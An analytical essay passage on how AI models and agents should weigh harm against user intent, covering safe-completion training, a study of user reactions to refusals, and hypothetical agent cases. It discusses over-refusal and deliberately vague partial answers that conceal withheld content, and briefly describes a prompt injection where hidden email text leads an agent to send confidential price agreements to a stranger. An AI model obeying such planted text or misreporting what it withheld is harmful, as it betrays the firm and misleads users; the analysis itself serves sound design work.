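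In Version C, a blame-free review would let the saboteur help improve the approval screen and keep their access to the database. A firm can avoid this by holding a separate disciplinary inquiry when there is specific evidence of deliberate harm, under a rule that staff know in advance. The inquiry should gather its own evidence from logs and other records. If it uses what employees said in the blame-free review, they will say much less in the next one.

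### Safe completions

OpenAI's earlier models learned to answer requests that looked innocent and refuse those that looked harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example of how this fails in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The older OpenAI model o3 gave them technical details about igniting firework material from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

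The alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to train a model on the safety of its answer. A grading model scores each answer between 0 and 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is:

r = h × s

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A model can be helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general one scores 0.6 and 1.0. The detailed answer gets a reward of 0.2 and the general one 0.6, so training favours the general one. OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe in requests about crime. An answer is now unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a question about how car thieves work gets a broad overview.

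Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so a second experiment changed only the safety training. In that experiment, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on most malicious ones. It declined slightly on malicious prompts about crime, but the additional failures were probably minor.

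The method also made failures less severe. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, judged answers from the new training to be about as safe as those from the old (90% were rated safe, compared with 87%). They found the new training's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old training's in 30%, with the rest ties.

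Safe completions still depend partly on intent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others. Refusals also remain part of later research such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), which tries to make them more constructive without changing when the model refuses.

The idea only partly applies to agents. An agent can't partly delete a record, but it can archive it, save an email as a draft or work on a copy. A larger difference is that the danger of a written answer depends mostly on its content, while deleting 4,100 customer records may be routine at one firm and disastrous at another. Even an agent that judges the action rather than the user therefore has to find out what the records' owner wants.

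### How users react to refusals

Even a good rule for refusing may drive honest users away. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people with different motives react to refusals. They gave 480 people in the United States neutral requests and told them why they were supposedly making each one. A participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book, or looking for jokes to use against a particular group. The participants then rated ready-made replies, eight each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. There were five types of reply:

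- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related information
- *partial compliance*, a general answer without actionable details
- a full answer

The assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings. Whether the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered most. People liked full answers best, even when their motive was harmful. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance best, and it hurt their opinion of the model less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Yet the nine models the researchers tested rarely used it, and the systems that score answers during training often ranked it last. The researchers conclude that designers should put more effort into writing thoughtful refusals than into detecting intent.

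The results don't fully support that conclusion, because the ratings measure how people feel about a reply, and a pleasant reply can still help an adversary. Participants who role-played harmful motives also reacted worse to refusals than those who role-played innocent ones, and the researchers accept that detecting intent would still add value by directing refusals at the right people. Nobody could check that participants stayed in their roles, and a real adversary would probably care more about the details a reply withholds than about its tone.

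Another drawback of partial compliance is that, in this study, it meant a deliberately vague reply that didn't admit to holding anything back. This matters more for agents, which should say when they do less than the user asked. If an agent archived the records but let the employee believe it had deleted them, the firm might tell a customer that their data no longer existed.

### Restraint by harm, consequences by intent

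An intermediate view is that the possible harm should determine what the agent refuses, delays or makes reversible, while the evidence of intent should determine what happens to the person afterwards, from a correction to a police referral.

This division fits what the agent and the reviewer can each know. While the agent is working, it has only the conversation and the files it has read, but making an archive is little trouble for an honest user. People with different intentions might also send the same message, which favours a policy that works without telling them apart. After the harm, a reviewer has days instead of seconds, can hear the employee's explanation and can compare it with other records. The reviewer needs that time because wrongly dismissing an employee does serious harm.

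In October 2026 OpenAI adopted rules for ChatGPT that partly follow this pattern. Its new limits on information about past mass attacks apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, Bot Mutiny reports. But the model also becomes more cautious about information that people could misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, so its response depends on evidence of intent as well as on the subject.

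That exception is reasonable, because an estimate of the likely harm has to include what the user has revealed. If the employee typed "this will teach them" before approving the deletion, an agent that disregarded the remark would be ignoring evidence about what was going to happen. A statement of good intent deserves less weight, because adversaries often make one too, whereas harmless people rarely pretend to be hostile. So a hostile remark can justify more restraint, but reassurance alone shouldn't persuade the agent to take an irreversible action.

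The main objection to restraint based on possible harm is that it hinders experts with dangerous but legitimate jobs the most, such as the Hugging Face staff whose requests were blocked while they investigated a break-in. Verified permission for a particular task would help them.

### Who may impose which response

| Party | Possible responses | What it usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Ask, decline, wait for a second approval, choose a reversible action | The conversation and the files it has read |
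| Employer | Correct, retrain, restrict access, suspend, dismiss, report to the police | The employee's job, history and explanation |
| Vendor | Warn, limit features, suspend or close an account, refer to the police | The account's activity, but often not who was using it |
| Authorities | Demand records, search, prosecute | Whatever they can lawfully collect |

An agent that suspects the employee should limit its response to the task in question. It can decline to delete the records, but it shouldn't refuse to help with next week's invoices as a punishment. If the firm wants the agent to report suspicious requests, the firm should say who receives the reports and tell its staff that the agent sends them.

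The employer is best placed to judge its own staff, but it may also be at fault for a badly designed approval screen. The employee should therefore be told the evidence and have a chance to answer it, preferably in front of someone who didn't design the system.

A vendor can cut off an adversary faster than anyone else. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), users who break the rules can lose access or face other penalties. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), users who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualises children see a warning, receive a referral to specialist support and lose access for 24 hours, while repeat offenders risk permanent removal. A one-day suspension does limited damage if the system has misread a request, so OpenAI can impose it without much inquiry into motive.

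Vendors lack context, though, as in Bickert's example of a Facebook user who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend to dinner. In the deleted-records case, closing the firm's account would also stop every innocent colleague's work. The vendor should warn the firm and let it deal with its employee, unless the firm itself is under suspicion.

Only the authorities can impose criminal penalties or compel people to hand over evidence. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Deleting customer records wouldn't meet the second condition. Companies can also approach the police themselves. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so twice within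 six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. A vendor could publish a general standard and the number of referrals that proved mistaken without revealing how its detectors work.

### The three views applied

A useful fourth test is a deceived user, such as the purchasing clerk whose agent read hidden text in a supplier's email and sent the firm's price agreements to a stranger. The table extends the graded view to the agent's own decisions, although someone could support graded discipline without wanting an agent to judge its user.

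| Case | Intent decides everything | Intent decides nothing | Harm guides the agent, intent guides the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Agent trusts the employee and deletes; firm explains the mistake | Agent archives; firm improves the screen | Agent archives; firm explains the mistake and improves the screen |
| Version B | Agent trusts the employee and deletes; firm corrects them | Agent archives; firm improves the screen | Agent archives; firm corrects the employee and may restrict their access |
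| Version C | Agent deletes unless it detects the purpose; firm dismisses the employee if it finds out | Agent archives; employee keeps their access | Agent archives; firm restricts access early and dismisses if the evidence is strong |
| Deceived clerk | Agent trusts the clerk and sends the file; firm forgives them | Agent blocks the transfer; nobody looks for the stranger | Agent blocks the transfer; firm warns the clerk and reports the attack |

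The clerk's case is the clearest argument against letting an agent rely on its user's intent. The clerk is honest, so even an agent that judged the clerk's intent perfectly would have no reason to stop. A rule requiring confirmation before sending confidential files to unfamiliar addresses would stop the transfer. But if nobody then asks who planted the text, the stranger can try again with another clerk.

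In version C, the agent's restraint also provides evidence of the employee's intent. Once the agent has archived the records and told the employee that 3,200 of them belong to recent customers, someone who made an honest mistake has no reason to go back and destroy the archive. If the employee tries to do so the next day, version A becomes very hard to believe.

Often there will be no such second attempt. Suppose the firm investigates and still puts the probability of sabotage at 40%. Under the invented thresholds, it can remove the employee's permission to delete records and suspend them during the inquiry, but it can't justify dismissal. When the inquiry ends, a saboteur who hid their purpose well will keep the job and be treated the same as the employee in version B. An innocent employee may lose a permission because of a suspicion they can't disprove. The firm can make this fairer by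 basing the restriction on what it can prove, that the employee approved a list of several thousand customers without due care. It can also restore the permission after a period of careful work.
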